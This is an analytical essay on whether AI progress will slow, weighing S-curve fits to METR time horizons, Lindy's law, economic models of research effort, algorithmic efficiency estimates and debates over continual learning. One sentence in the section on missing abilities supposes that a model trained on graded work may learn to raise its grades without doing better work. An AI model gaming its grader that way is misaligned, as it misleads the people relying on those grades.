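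*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The fit put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point, so the fit implied that time horizons would level off at about twice their mid-2025 level, well under ten hours. By September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours.

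The fit was fragile because it minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Errors in minutes are largest for the newest models, so a handful of points determined most of the curve's shape. Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge this, and they did not claim to have a firm forecast. They argued that the data alone could not rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and the example above shows why they were right.

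### Alexander's reply and the answers to it

The writer Scott Alexander responds to the S-curve objection in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He agrees that every exponential must end, but denies that it is likely to end just when someone is analysing it. His examples are repeated UN projections that falling birth rates would level off, repeated energy forecasts that the growth of solar power would stop, and the S-curve of Ge and colleagues.

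He writes that the best way to predict a bend in a trend is to understand the process behind it. An engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and an economist could have seen that no country would pay for its successor. Without such understanding, he falls back on Lindy's law, the idea that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the era of scaling up language models from 2019, which gives seven more years. He puts the chance that it lasts less than two more at 22%, using Gott's rule with T = 7. Anyone who expects an earlier end should therefore offer an explicit model of AI progress or explain why Lindy's law does not apply.

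This is a strong reply to people who treat the word "sigmoid" as a forecast, but it is less effective against a reasoned case for a drop-off. He chose his examples because they were failed predictions of levelling off, so they cannot show how often such predictions succeed. The 22% depends on the 2019 starting date, and with the faster pace since early 2024 it becomes 42%. He also reports that forecasters who study the inputs expect AI to keep scaling at its current rate for another few years. That is knowledge of a time scale, and Caves allows the rule to be used only when there is no such knowledge.

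The default itself involves a further choice. Lindy's law in Alexander's wording is about the average remaining life, but in Gott's rule it is the median that equals the present age, and the average is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) contains a proof that if expected remaining life is always proportional to age, lifetimes must follow a power law. Using the version of that law set out by Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, an average remaining life equal to the present age requires squaring Gott's formula:

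P = (T / (T + t))²

Alexander's 22% then becomes 40%. The chance of three more years at the pace since early 2024 drops from 48% to 23%, and the figure for deep learning since 2012 drops from 82% to 68%. Facts about AI don't determine which formula is right.

The blogger Matt Runchey objects in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* that analysts can adjust the doubling time of METR's exponential after each new model, but nobody has stated in advance which result would make them abandon the exponential. He prefers models that specify a date and a pattern, so that they can be clearly proved wrong. This demand is fair, and it applies equally to forecasters who predict an S-curve, because they can keep postponing the slowdown if they give no date for it.

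Runchey also borrows an idea from the physicist Didier Sornette, who argues that the largest events in complex systems often have causes that were absent in ordinary times. If a drop-off or an acceleration had such a cause, no one could have predicted it by fitting a curve to earlier data.

### How S-curves add up to steady growth

A trend can outlast every method that contributes to it. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each improved quickly, approached its limits and gave way to the next.

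If we assume for simplicity that AI methods multiply each other's effects, the long-run rate at which the time horizon doubles is the number of new methods per year times the doublings each one brings. Suppose each method eventually makes the horizon eight times longer, which is three doublings, and then yields no further gains. If one such method arrives every year, the horizon doubles three times a year on average, and the overall trend looks exponential even though each method's contribution follows an S-curve. If such methods arrive only every three years, or arrive every year but each only doubles the horizon, the average falls to one doubling a year.

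Ge and colleagues prove a related result for a fixed stock of methods. They multiply several S-curves, one for each method, with bends evenly spaced in time. The product grows exponentially until the first bend. Its growth rate then falls roughly linearly as one curve after another flattens, and the product levels off only after the last bend. With five equal methods, the growth rate falls from five units to four, then three, and so on. A field that stops inventing new methods but has many in progress should therefore slow gradually.

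Growth would fall sharply only if one method was providing nearly all of it when that method ran out, and no replacement was ready. The authors think AI may be in roughly that position. They split each model's ability into a base part, from pretraining and other ordinary training, and a reasoning part. They estimated that the base part passed the bend in its growth curve in November 2024 and that the reasoning part would do so in June 2026. Their projection stayed close to an exponential trend until July 2026 and then levelled off.

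Epoch's index shows no such levelling off in data up to September 2026, but two or three months is too short a time to test it. The multiplication is also an assumption, as the authors say, and so is the division into only two parts. If developers are improving a dozen things at once, the same mathematics gives a much gentler decline.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmark discoveries behind current models. Starting from the beginning of modern deep learning in 2010, the gaps between them are seven, five and two years. The shrinking gaps seem to suggest that the trend will last, but people tend to divide recent history more finely than older history, so a method that seems like a landmark now may look like a detail in 2040.

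The blogger rob137 compares new methods to petrol stations that appear out of the mist just as a driver is running low on fuel. Drivers can't plan for them, but so far they have appeared often enough. He thinks both camps are predicting something unusual, either an end to decades of compounding progress or abilities that would have seemed like science fiction five years ago. But progress could also slow gradually if new methods arrive less often, and that requires nothing unusual.

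### The slowdown reports of 2024

AI had a small test of this kind in late 2024. After GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, most people in the industry expected larger models to keep bringing large gains. Then The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. In December, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that only a month earlier, the prevailing belief had been that scaling would continue for the foreseeable future. Now prominent insiders were abandoning that belief, including Ilya Sutskever, perhaps its best-known supporter.

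Two of these authors, Narayanan and Kapoor, had expected the old approach to run out at some point. Their June 2024 essay *AI scaling myths* was subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when."

The programmer Simon Willison (2024), summarising the December essay, noted that no large company had made a convincing leap since GPT-4. He wrote that the new story in the industry was that scaling up models was dead and that "inference scaling", which means giving a model more computation for each answer, would replace it. But Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told TIME in November 2024 that every tenfold increase in scale had required different innovations, and he did not expect progress to slow overall.

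When newspapers reported that the old driver of progress was failing, the next one was already public. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, about two months earlier, in September 2024. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* points out that headlines about a slowdown appeared around the time OpenAI announced o3, which improved on o1's science scores after only three months.

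METR's time horizons and Epoch's index have both risen faster since 2024 than before, which supports persistence. The reports that pretraining was bringing smaller gains may have been right, but a forecaster who concluded from them that AI progress overall would slow would have been wrong.

But this happened only once, with a method that worked best where a program could check the answers. Researchers replaced one fading source of progress without a visible gap, which doesn't establish that they will manage it again or that the next method will arrive before the present one fades. Progress would drop off if even one replacement came late and the older methods could add little by then.

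### Other technologies

Older technologies are useful comparisons because we know how their trends ended, but comparing them with AI needs some care. Aircraft speed and the number of transistors on a chip are physical quantities, whereas a time horizon is, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, a statistical estimate.

Computer chips provide the clearest example of a sudden break. For about three decades, engineers who shrank a transistor could also lower its voltage, so chips ran faster without running hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2005, because lowering voltages further would have let too much current leak through transistors that were switched off. The clock speed of desktop processors had risen from tens of megahertz in the early 1990s to nearly 4 gigahertz, but it did not double again in the next twenty years.

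Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued after that break. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip and to build the graphics chips that AI now runs on. Even single-processor performance slowed in stages. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* puts its growth at 52% a year until 2003, 23% until 2011, 12% until 2015 and 3.5% after that. The first slowdown halved the number of doublings a year, but the full fall of nine tenths took more than a decade. Growth in clock speed therefore dropped off, while single-processor performance slowed more gradually and the number of transistors kept growing.

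A series of S-curves can end because nobody wants to pay for the next one. The aircraft speed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h for decades, which Alexander attributes to a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything better. Hobbs and colleagues compare a stall in AI to passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off much lower after 30 years of rapid gains. Gott's rule would have given that trend a 91% chance of lasting three more years, but engineers in 1960 already knew that drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so they had good reason to think the chance was lower. Anyone making a similar argument about AI has to identify a comparable obstacle.

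Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied cost data for 53 technologies. They modeled each cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by the technology's usual percentage plus a random shock that later years do not undo. They then made forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with what happened. The model predicted fairly well how quickly forecast errors would grow. It has no ceiling or built-in change in the rate, so its central forecast is always that the past average rate will continue.

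That supports persistence as a central estimate, but the model also implies that forecasts based on short records are less accurate. In the model's simplest form, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, is proportional to τ + τ²/m. For a three-year forecast, using three years of data instead of fourteen makes this error about 65% larger. The sample also over-represents technologies that succeeded for long enough to leave good records.

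The examples above are famous cases, so they don't show how often trends break suddenly rather than slow gradually, and the answer varies by measure even within one industry. They do suggest that sharp breaks are more likely in narrow measures that depend on a single physical effect or method. Broad measures can draw on several sources of improvement and tend to slow in stages. Gains from reinforcement learning could therefore fall suddenly without causing an equally sudden fall in a broad index of AI progress, unless reinforcement learning has become the source of nearly all the improvement.

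Research on technological discontinuities does not provide the missing count of drop-offs, because it counts upward jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that single advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress are rare, with about five verified cases. Such a jump takes a remarkable invention, but progress can drop off just because ordinary inventions become scarcer. Ability would then keep rising, only more slowly, so progress could lose most of its speed within a year without counting as a discontinuity.

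## Whether more research effort uses up the easy gains

The drop-off assumption depends on focused research soon exhausting what there is to find. Economists have good evidence that ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and this is probably true of AI too. But in the usual economic model of research, concentrated effort speeds up progress at first, and progress slows markedly only once effort stops growing. Even then, the rate falls over several years. For it to fall by two thirds within one year, developers would have to cut their research effort drastically or run into a limit that the model leaves out.

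### The case that easy gains are plentiful

In his 2022 essay, porby argued that AI research was nowhere near running out of easy gains. He compared researchers to people lying under an apple tree who reach behind them without looking and still find more fruit than they can eat.

He began by noting that the successful ideas had been simple. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had essentially the same design as GPT-1 and GPT-2 and was mainly much bigger. Many other advances started as hunches, and convincing explanations of why they worked came years later, if at all. AI researchers could make progress by trying things and keeping what worked, whereas progress in neuroscience depends on understanding. Talented newcomers to AI could therefore make original contributions within a few months.

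Porby also pointed out that different designs reached similar results. Most leading language models are transformers, networks that process all the words of a passage in parallel during training. He thought transformers had become dominant largely because they came early and were easy to train on many chips at once. A recurrent network, which reads text one piece at a time, had recently matched them at similar sizes. If many designs work, then when one line of research fails, others will replace it.

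However, people find the simple ideas with large effects first in a new field, so a run of them in the past doesn't show that many remain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much individual ideas had contributed. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate reductions multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only a factor of 7.9 because their benefits overlapped.

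Two other changes mattered far more at large scale. Researchers switched from LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017, to transformers, and they found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues attribute to these two changes 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Porby was right that researchers find small improvements easily, but most of the gain came from rare large ones.

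The same experiments weaken his point about similar designs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8 times at a lenient accuracy target and 29 times at a stricter one, which takes more compute to reach. So two designs that perform equally in small tests may perform very differently in large ones. But Gundlach and colleagues tested only a basic LSTM, and newer recurrent networks like porby's example may stay closer to the transformer as compute grows.

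And if many designs do equally well, switching between them gives researchers more to try without improving their results. Porby saw this objection and replied that researchers can also change a model's inputs, outputs and training task. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, which became important two years later, is a good example of this, because it changed the training task and could start from an existing model.

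### Chinchilla and the data barrier

Porby's essay included a test of his argument. In 2022 DeepMind published results from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). Developers had been following earlier advice to spend most of their extra compute on bigger networks. DeepMind found that they should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. For the same compute, a smaller network trained on more text would have done better than the largest models of the time.

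Developers now needed far more text, and they had already collected huge parts of the internet. Porby thought fears of a shortage were misplaced, because few researchers had worked seriously on data when they didn't need to, and now many would. They could try to get more out of the same text, add video, have models generate some of their own training material, or pay people to write. He asked his readers whether, in 2025, the field would see data as a barrier with no promising way around it, and he clearly expected the answer to be no.

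80,000 Hours judges that reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks largely solves the data problem, because developers can train each new model on correct solutions from earlier ones. These solutions include the full chain of reasoning that leads to a correct answer, which most web pages lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists artificially generated data alongside internet text and images as a normal part of training.

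The test was fairly easy to pass, since one promising workaround was enough. That workaround also works best on problems with checkable answers. Porby had noted that people learn to reason without reading trillions of words, so a far more efficient way of learning must exist. Developers haven't found it, and 80,000 Hours still lists the inability to learn from small amounts of data among current systems' biggest weaknesses. The commenter who compared internet text to coal expected the shortage to start to matter only in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so the situation in 2025 doesn't prove him wrong either.

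Still, porby named the obstacle and the date in advance, which makes this better evidence than a success story chosen afterwards. He also correctly described how researchers moved to work on an input when it became scarce.

Chinchilla supports both sides. The discovery was a better way to divide compute between parameters and data, and it needed no new kind of network. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 scale, worth about 14 months of progress if efficiency triples every year. But developers can make that correction only once.

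### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence that research uses up the easy gains comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each one achieves. It finds that research effort rose substantially across a wide range of industries, products and firms, while research productivity fell sharply. In its clearest example, Moore's law, keeping up the doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

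This supports half of the drop-off assumption. Ideas got harder to find in every area Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied, and it would be odd if AI were different. But Moore's law continued for decades while each researcher achieved less and less. The research workforce grew eighteenfold over about 45 years, which is only 6% or 7% a year, or roughly one doubling for every five doublings of chip density. In the earlier working-paper version (2017), they attribute exponential growth to large increases in research effort that offset falling productivity.

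Progress can stay steady even as ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows quickly enough to compensate.

### A model of research effort

Economists often describe this relationship with the formula

g = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, g is its growth rate, S is research effort, and θ is a constant for how productive research is overall. The number λ sets how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The number β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises.

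Forethought, a research organisation, uses a closely related model for AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It chose the model because people find the easier ideas first and each idea tends to improve efficiency by some percentage instead of a fixed amount. Similar models explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant through the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Forethought warns that much of this evidence is indirect and that a wrong formula could overturn its conclusions.

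Suppose first that effort stays constant. Only A then changes on the right-hand side, and each 1% rise in A lowers g by about β%. Since A grows at the rate g, the growth rate itself shrinks at the rate βg:

dg/dt = −β × g²

If the growth rate starts at g0, its value after t years is

g(t) = g0 / (1 + β × g0 × t)

Now suppose that effort grows at a steady rate n. The term S^λ pushes g up at the rate λn, while the term A^(−β) pulls it down at the rate βg. The two cancel when

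g = λn / β

If g is above this value, it falls, and if g is below, it rises, so progress settles at this rate. Doubling the growth rate of effort doubles the long-run rate of progress.

Suppose λ and β are both 0.5 and efficiency starts out tripling every year. The formula uses continuous growth rates, so tripling means g0 = ln 3, or about 1.10. The table shows how fast efficiency is growing at each moment, as a yearly multiple.

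| Research effort | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Total gain in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3.0× | 2.0× | 1.7× | 1.5× | 7× |
| Quadrupled once, then flat | 9.0× | 2.8× | 2.0× | 1.7× | 18× |
| Tripling every year | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× | 27× |

Quadrupling research effort doubles the growth rate at first. Because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, the rate falls back to its old value after about 11 months and to less than half of that after three years. Even so, the extra effort produces more than twice the total gain of flat effort. To keep the old rate, the field must triple its effort every year, reaching 27 times the starting level by the end of the third year.

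The values of λ and β are illustrative, and nobody has measured them well for AI. But the general pattern doesn't depend on them. In this model, focused effort speeds progress up at first, and progress slows markedly only if effort stops growing or grows much more slowly than before.

That slowdown is also too gradual to count as a drop-off. A year after effort stops growing, the rate of progress in the example is still 65% of its old value, and it takes more than three and a half years to fall to a third of that value. It would fall that far within a year only if developers cut their research effort to about a sixth of what it was.

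A very large surge in research effort could produce a sharper fall in the rate of progress. If effort jumped fourteenfold and then stayed flat, the rate would shoot up, then fall by two thirds from its peak within a year. Efficiency would still be growing 3.8-fold a year at that point, which is faster than before the surge. So a forecaster who predicts a sharp fall after a burst of research should say whether the fall is from the peak or from the rate before the surge.

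Algorithmic efficiency is also only part of AI progress. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, three years of flat research effort would slow the growth of effective compute from twelvefold a year to about sixfold. The continuous growth rate would then be 72% of what it was. If time horizons kept pace with effective compute, progress at that rate would still count as persistence.

### How quickly returns diminish in AI

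The ratio λ/β determines how fast effort has to grow. Forethought calls this ratio r and defines it as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the worked example, r is 1. The higher r is, the more slowly ideas get harder to find.

Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software, mostly measuring effort by the number of researchers. The last column shows how fast effort would need to grow to keep efficiency tripling every year.

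| Field | Central estimate of r | Yearly growth in effort needed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 3.9× |
| Linear programming (a method of planning within limits) | 1.1 | 2.7× |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 2.2× |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | 2.0× |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | 1.4× |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition, where r is likely between 0.8 and 2.4. Research effort would have to nearly quadruple every year if r is 0.8, and grow by about 60% a year if r is 2.4. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

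These estimates leave out improvements that developers make after training, such as better tools and prompts, as well as entirely new abilities. Forethought adjusts for both, and its best guess for r is 1 to 4. 80,000 Hours considers a research workforce that must double every one to three years to keep progress constant. With efficiency tripling every year, that implies an r between about 1.6 and 4.8.

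A low enough r would make the drop-off assumption much more plausible. If efficiency is tripling every year and research effort then stays constant, β must be at least 1.8 for the rate of improvement to fall to a third of its starting value within a year. Since λ is normally no greater than 1, r would have to be 0.55 or less, and none of the central estimates in the table is that low. The condition is easier to meet if algorithms are improving more than threefold a year, because faster progress uses up ideas sooner. With sixfold growth a year, an r of 0.9 would be low enough, and the estimate for computer chess is below that.

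### How fast algorithms are improving

Unfortunately, the starting rate is itself very uncertain. These are estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency:

| Source | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× | not given |
| Epoch AI, language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| 80,000 Hours | 3× | not given |
| Forethought | 4× | "substantial uncertainty" |

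A newer method gives higher figures and a much wider range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the approach behind Epoch's index to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and on the quality of its algorithms b:

C = k × log F + b

The estimate of k comes from families of models that share the same algorithms and data but differ in compute. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency.

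Because this figure is an exponential, small differences in k change it a lot. Across the three generations, k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, and the central estimates ranged from fourfold to twentyfold. Including statistical error, Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain to fiftyfold. When they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was ninefold, with a range from threefold to fortyfold.

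On their scale, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. If algorithms had stopped improving while compute kept growing, capability would have risen by the remaining 0.25 units a year, or 45% of the old pace, which is above the threshold for a drop-off. But the estimate for algorithms alone ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, and at 0.5, less than a tenth of the old pace would have remained.

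Another problem Gundlach and colleagues find is that the measured gain depends on the baseline algorithm. Their example is a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it doesn't grow when compared with an ordinary transformer, because it is twice as high at every size.

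These estimates are too imprecise to show whether the easy gains are already running out. Even a drop in the yearly gain from sixfold to threefold would be well within the range that Ho and colleagues give.

### What the model leaves out

The formula has no ceiling, so progress never stops suddenly. If research effort stays flat, efficiency keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Real problems do have ceilings, because nobody can improve on the best possible algorithm. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms in general, which found that close to half of the types studied had hardly improved over several decades when used on very large problems. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

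Researchers who concentrate on one narrow problem may therefore stop making progress, however many of them there are. For AI software as a whole, Forethought expects r to fall to zero near the physical limits, but sees no good reason to think those limits are just above human ability. Training the first systems that match human researchers will probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while a person grows up, which suggests that AI learning could still become much more efficient.

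The formula also treats ideas as a single stock that researchers gradually use up, but a new method can make more ideas available. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models need more computation for each answer. At a threefold gain per year, that equals about two years of ordinary progress. The formula would represent such a method as a sudden rise in θ.

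A long wait between such discoveries is a more plausible cause of a drop-off than the smooth exhaustion in the formula. But a large discovery can take years to deliver its full gains. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels and several hundred times as efficient at 2023 levels, so this one invention kept adding to measured efficiency as training runs grew. As long as compute keeps growing, a shortage of new inventions might take years to show up fully in the measurements.

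Experiments need compute, which also complicates Epoch's estimates of r. Researchers had more computing power every year over the periods these estimates cover, so some of the gains that the formula attributes to researchers may have come from the extra compute. Each increase in the scale of hardware may also have made new easy discoveries possible. For these reasons, if the amount of hardware stays fixed, Forethought lowers its best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. The bottom of that range is low enough for progress to drop off once effort stops growing.

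Better algorithms partly make up for a shortage of compute, because each experiment then needs less of it. Developers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how one method will perform at a larger scale is easier than discovering which of many methods will work best there. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea with large benefits at scale may look modest, or even harmful, in a small test, so developers who can run only small tests might discard it.

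Their own results need some caution for the same reason. They trained transformers with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the trends to the far larger training runs of 2023, so a small error in the measured slope would change the final figures a great deal. If they are right that growing compute produced most of the measured efficiency gains, a halt in that growth would threaten algorithmic progress more than researchers using up the easy ideas would.

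## Whether the remaining problems are harder in kind

Progress could drop off even with no shortage of ideas if current methods cannot solve the remaining problems. AI has advanced fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, but much paid work cannot be checked this way. That work also requires abilities that critics think language models lack, above all learning on the job. So far these gaps have made AI less useful than its benchmark scores suggest, but they have not slowed measured progress. AI is also improving at messy work, from a much lower level, though nobody has shown how the pace compares with that on tidy tasks.

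### Four abilities that may be missing

Continual learning is the ability to keep gaining lasting skills from experience after deployment. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once developers release it. It can pick up a user's preferences within a session, because the conversation is part of its input, but it loses them when the session ends. Developers can retrain it on new experience, but this tends to damage skills it learned earlier.

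Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets out of each example. People need far fewer examples than AI does, without doing more computation. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expects training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many.

Long projects with unclear goals are hard to train for because the result arrives late. A company founder has to decide what to work on, and may wait a year to find out whether the choice was good. Even then, it's hard to tell which decision caused the outcome.

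Finally, some work has no automatic test of quality. A program can check a proof but not a marketing plan or a novel. Developers can ask people or other AI models to grade such work, but a model trained this way may learn to get higher grades without doing better work.

These problems overlap. An AI that learned as much from each experience as a person does could learn most jobs by doing them, including jobs with vague goals. One discovery might therefore solve several of these problems at once, but without it they might all remain.

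### Learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their mistakes. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to rewrite transcripts and pick clips for his show. He rated their work five out of ten and found no way to make them improve as a human editor would. He compared working with them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions.

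Patel gave even odds that AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He thought that if all progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also pointed to AI companies' spending on training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such things for themselves. He described a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel replied that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains many such small tasks, so separate training for each would never be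 worthwhile.

The point about macrophages is stronger than the point about companies. Teaching a model a common skill once and copying it to every user saves money even if each copy of the model could learn the skill alone, and Patel accepts this for browsers and similar tools. Companies' spending on this training is therefore weak evidence of when they expect continual learning.

Patel also borrows an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who rejects the usual explanation that AI has had a limited economic effect because businesses adopt new technology slowly. Byrnes says skilled immigrants find work straight away, and an AI with the same abilities would too. In December, Patel put the revenue of AI companies four orders of magnitude below what it would be if their models could do what knowledge workers do. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports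 that this revenue had passed $50 billion a year by July 2026. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so the gap is now closer to three orders of magnitude, and by Byrnes's test the missing abilities have become less of a handicap.

Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach superhuman intelligence. He thinks reaching it will take a learning method closer to the brain's, and that once an early version of that method is impressive, it would take little further work to get far beyond human ability. If he is right, AI progress could slow sharply and then accelerate even more sharply.

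Patel expects smoother progress. In his December essay he compares continual learning to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 demonstrated this ability in 2020, and models have been getting better at it since. He expected companies to release a first version of continual learning in 2026 and to need another five to ten years to reach the human level. Gradual improvement over that period would not cause a sudden drop in the rate of progress.

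### Progress without solving the problem

Greenblatt replied to Patel that AI and people differ in degree. A person at work notices that something went well or badly and adjusts. Reinforcement learning works the same way, but current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. Both weaknesses were shrinking. He also doubted that learning on the job was the main obstacle for most tasks. In mid-2025, AI could not match software engineers given three hours on a problem, and he thought it usually failed because it was confused or bad at acting as an agent.

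Running many copies of an AI can also make up for slow learning. In a reply to Patel's December essay, one writer imagines AI that needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job. If tens of thousands of copies do that job and developers combine what they learn, the group may still learn it faster than one person would. This works only where the same job exists in thousands of places. The writer concedes that AI could not learn to win wars this way, because nobody can put a thousand copies in a thousand wars. Patel adds that the returns would diminish, since the second thousand AI consultants would see much the same problems as the first.

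Events in late 2025 supported Greenblatt. Wiblin recalls that Patel's interviews did much to shape the industry's mood that autumn. Guests said that AI needed continual learning or some other major advance before it could do significant jobs. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November, and within weeks programmers were handing it whole projects. As far as Wiblin could tell, no one had made progress on any of the supposed obstacles. More data and computation had made errors at each step rare enough that long chains of steps often succeeded.

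That is strong evidence that progress on measured tasks can continue despite a missing ability, but weaker evidence about jobs as a whole, because the programmers were delegating well-specified work.

### Critics who expected a limit, and what came next

*A Bear Case* (Thane Ruthenis, 2025) makes the sharpest prediction that current methods will not transfer. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to bring no meaningful gains outside fields where answers are easy to check. He thought language models do well on problems close to their training data but fail on others that a person would find almost identical. He expected them to become useful tools but never independent workers, and thought AGI would probably need a different approach and most likely arrive in the 2030s.

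Ruthenis named AI solving mathematics as one development that might invalidate the rest of his predictions, but he didn't expect it to happen. He expected reports of AI making discoveries, but thought they would prove misleading or cherry-picked on closer inspection.

One exception is OpenAI's announcement in May 2026 that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can occur among a set of points in a plane. Mathematicians were impressed. According to Wiblin, the model eliminated possible approaches until only one was left, which used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. The ideas it used were already in the literature, and few people had looked for a counterexample because most believed the conjecture.

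Resolving one conjecture is far from solving mathematics. Because proofs can be checked, even complete success in mathematics would not refute Ruthenis's main claim about other fields. But his view that models only reproduce solutions near their training data now looks too simple.

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman argued in *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) that people discover the later difficulties of some problems only by overcoming the earlier ones. In *AI is Racing Forward* (2024), he pointed out that researchers test AI on passing the bar exam and not on practising law. He imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming and seems about to win everything else, even though it has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate.

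Newman compared AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, moving very fast over a very long distance. His argument is about how far away human-level AI is, so it doesn't imply that progress will slow. By 2026, when he wrote *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, he thought AI was starting to speed up its own development. He expected some of the forces behind recent progress to fade over the next few years, but AI to keep advancing indefinitely.

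### What reinforcement learning adds

The dispute over transfer depends partly on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally after pretraining. If it only adds reliability, its gains will run out once the model does all those tasks on the first attempt, and further progress will have to come from other methods.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts, often hundreds.

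A simple example shows how this can happen. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem at each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises the chance to 60% on 70 of them but lowers it to zero on the other 30.

| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
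|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

Training has made this model far more useful and narrowed its range, because it now tries only the approaches that earned rewards.

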